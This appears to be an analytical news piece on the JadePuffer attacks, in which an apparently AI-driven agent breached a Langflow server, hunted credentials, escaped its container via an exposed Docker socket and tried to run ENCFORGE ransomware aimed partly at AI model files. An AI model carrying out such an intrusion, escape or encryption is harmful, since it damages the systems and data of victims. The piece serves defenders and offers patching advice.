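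Both break-ins also came from the same internet address, which Clark said on the Microsoft podcast had made them easy to link. Sysdig had published that address too, but an imitator would find it harder to reuse than the email address. The attacker had to receive the Langflow server's replies, which meant controlling the machine at that internet address or sending traffic through it. A rented machine can pass to a new customer, but that customer would be unlikely to attack the same server within weeks and use the same email address. Together, the shared internet and email addresses make a single operator very likely, although they don't show that the agent used the same language model.

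Morin gave another reason on the podcast, saying that both ransom notes contained the same cryptocurrency wallet. Morin probably misspoke, because the July note has no wallet.

### From the container to the host

The agent first searched for cloud keys, database logins and access tokens. It then tried to log in to internal database and cache services with the credentials it found, but Clark does not report whether any of them worked.

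Langflow ran in a container, which should have kept the agent off the host machine. However, the container had access to the Docker socket, which can give a program control of the host. The Hacker News (2026) advises treating such unrestricted access as a misconfiguration, and Langflow doesn't need it.

The agent tried to download ENCFORGE from the operator's server, but the file did not arrive. It then wrote a series of scripts to reach the host. Clark counts six scripts in five minutes and 24 seconds, but the published timeline lists seven versions over five minutes and 27 seconds. The last version was meant to put ENCFORGE on the host, run it and check the result.

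Clark sees the switch from a simple download to a container escape as a sign of an AI agent, like the corrected Nacos login in June. The timing is weaker evidence than it was then, because a person working with a coding assistant could have kept up more easily. The gaps between versions ran from 22 seconds to almost two and a half minutes, compared with 11 to 19 seconds between the steps of the Nacos exchange. Clark also writes that each version fixed a specific failure in the one before, but publishes only the final script, so readers can't check this.

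The longest gap came just before the agent added the real encryption run, and a person may have used that time to decide whether to go ahead. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 analysis for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu suggests that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries in a different ransomware attack, on a UK school. Retries in that attack came 40 to 101 seconds apart however large the change, while new tasks took minutes to start. In JadePuffer's case, the agent may simply have been waiting for a trial scan to finish.

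### Whether ENCFORGE encrypted anything

Sysdig's published evidence shows an attempt to encrypt files but not that it succeeded. ENCFORGE only scans for files unless its user adds an option to encrypt them. The agent's final script, which Clark publishes, ran a trial scan, started a real encryption run and then counted the files with ENCFORGE's new file extension. Clark does not publish the resulting count.

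ENCFORGE may never have reached the host. The final script was meant to copy it there from the container, but Clark last reports the file as missing from the container after the failed download, and does not explain how it could have got there later. Sysdig also obtained its copy of ENCFORGE from the operator's server rather than from the Langflow server, where it had captured one of the agent's files in June. However, the previous version of the script included a trial scan, and the agent's decision to add a real run suggests that the trial had worked.

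On the podcast, Clark said that the attackers "tried to run ransomware on the host" and that no AI models were accessible from this server. A successful run would therefore have encrypted files other than models.

Some coverage describes more damage than this. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports that ENCFORGE swept every version of a model on shared storage in one pass. Clark was describing what a single run would do at a company with several models on shared storage, not this attack. The Hacker News notes that Sysdig has not shown how many files, if any, ENCFORGE encrypted.

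### What the return suggests about the server

The operator did not need to have kept access to return to the server, because the original flaw was still open. ZeroFox nevertheless treats the return as proof that the operator had kept or regained access to the original victim's systems. The unrepaired flaw is also one of the signs that the server was probably a decoy. If the server belonged to a real business, either Sysdig had not warned the owner about the June attack or the owner had ignored the warning.

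The Docker socket is another small hint, because Clark does not mention one on the Langflow server in the first report, although the agent searched that machine thoroughly. Somebody may have added it between the attacks to see what an intruder would do, or the agent may have missed it in June. The container and its software also have generic names in the published script, with no mention of Langflow, but Clark may have changed them before publication.

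If the server was a decoy, the July attack probably had no real victim, but it would still show what the operator wanted to do and what tools the operator had.

The operator also took a risk by returning. The first report did not identify the server, but an operator who read it would have recognised the attack and known that Sysdig was watching. Perhaps the operator had not seen the report, or had left an agent to work through a list of vulnerable servers without checking which were safe to attack.

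### What ENCFORGE was built to attack

Clark argues that ENCFORGE was designed to target AI systems from the start. The best evidence is its built-in help text, which explains how to add file types to the standard list. The examples are LoRA adapters, which are small files that adapt a model to a particular task, and an old format for AI models. Someone writing a general-purpose program probably wouldn't think of those.

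But ENCFORGE could shut down an ordinary office as well as an AI company. Most of the file types it targets have nothing to do with AI. Clark lists 22 under AI headings, about an eighth of the total, and some of these, such as the Parquet data format, are common in ordinary data analysis. The full list includes Apple office documents and password stores. The program also contains Windows code that deletes the system's backup copies and closes Outlook and Word.

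Nobody outside the operation knows where ENCFORGE came from. It had no match in common threat databases. Clark said the operator probably used AI to build it, but that this is very hard to tell from a compiled program of this kind.

ZeroFox sees the better handling of the encryption key as a sign that the operator had learned from the mistake in June, but it also suggests that the operator may have had ENCFORGE before the first attack. In that case, the June mistake did not prompt the improvement. The operator would have had a good reason not to use ENCFORGE in June, because it needs access to the machine's files, and the agent had full control of MySQL but apparently not of the machine underneath.

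### The estimated cost of losing a model

Clark estimates that a business would pay $75,000 to $500,000 to rebuild one AI model it had adapted with its own data. The estimate covers several training runs and the engineers' time, but Clark doesn't show the calculation. There is no public evidence that anyone has had to pay such a cost because of ENCFORGE.

The estimate applies only to an organisation that has no usable copy of its model. A finished model is a set of files, so anyone with an offline copy can restore it and lose only the training done since the copy was made. Clark writes that encrypted models often can't be restored from backups, but also advises readers to keep offline copies for this purpose. An organisation that keeps its only copy of the training data on the same machine as the model would be worst off, because it would have to rebuild the data before retraining.

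### Why payment could work this time

ENCFORGE encrypts files with a random AES key, as the June program did with settings. It then encrypts that key with a public key built into ENCFORGE. Decrypting the AES key requires the matching private key, which the operator presumably has. There is no published, feasible way to work out a private key of this length from the public one.

The locked key can stay with the victim because it is useless without the private key. A victim who pays could send it to the operator, who could unlock it and send it back, so the operator does not need to receive anything from the victim's machine during the attack. In June, the operator could return the key only if a log had preserved it.

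A victim would still have to trust the operator to reply, and would need a working decryption program, which Clark does not report finding. According to the ransom note, each victim has a unique key. That can be true of the AES keys, but everyone attacked with this version of ENCFORGE would depend on the same private key. If the police seized that key, they could help all of these victims.

This also makes the note's main threat less convincing. The operator threatens to delete a victim's key permanently unless the victim makes contact within seven days, but deleting the private key would prevent the operator from helping any other victim who paid. The operator could still refuse to unlock one victim's files, which would be just as bad for that victim.

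ENCFORGE gives the operator a way to restore the files, so it is less destructive than the June code in that respect, although Clark's title describes ransomware "built to destroy AI models".

| | First attack, June 2026 | Second attack, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Short programs written during the attack, using MySQL's own encryption | ENCFORGE, a compiled program, with scripts to deliver it |
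| Scope | Settings and databases on a separate production server | About 180 file types on the Langflow server's host |
| Encryption key | Displayed once and not saved | Locked with the operator's public key |
| Theft of data | A code comment claimed a backup, but Sysdig found no sign of one | No sign of bulk theft, and ENCFORGE cannot send files |
| Demand | Bitcoin address and contact email, with no sum or deadline in the published text | Contact email and a seven-day deadline, with no sum |
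| Damage | 1,342 settings encrypted and several databases probably deleted | No confirmed encryption |

### Since July

Clark and Morin did not mention a third attack when they discussed JadePuffer in late August. In the July attack, the agent labeled the encryption run in a way that Clark interprets as marking one target in a wider campaign. The Hacker News asked Sysdig how large that campaign was and how confident Sysdig was in the link to JadePuffer, but had received no answer by publication. Sysdig's report identifies no other targets, so the agent may have been preparing for a campaign that never happened.

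ZeroFox had seen no imitators by 7 August. It said criminals were selling stolen access to AI models and chatbots without safety limits, but not a ready-made agent that could carry out a whole ransomware attack. Baciu attributes the later attack on the UK school to an affiliate of 3AM, a separate ransomware operation, and reports no connection to JadePuffer.

Clark recommends that owners of Langflow servers run version 1.3.0 or later, which closes the flaw that JadePuffer used both times. The Hacker News recommends at least version 1.9.1, because CISA has since added two newer Langflow flaws to its list of exploited flaws.

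As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an arrest or of the operator's identity. The server that supplied ENCFORGE was on Google's cloud, so Google may have the renter's account or payment records, unless the operator used a stolen account. Clark does not say whether Sysdig contacted Google.
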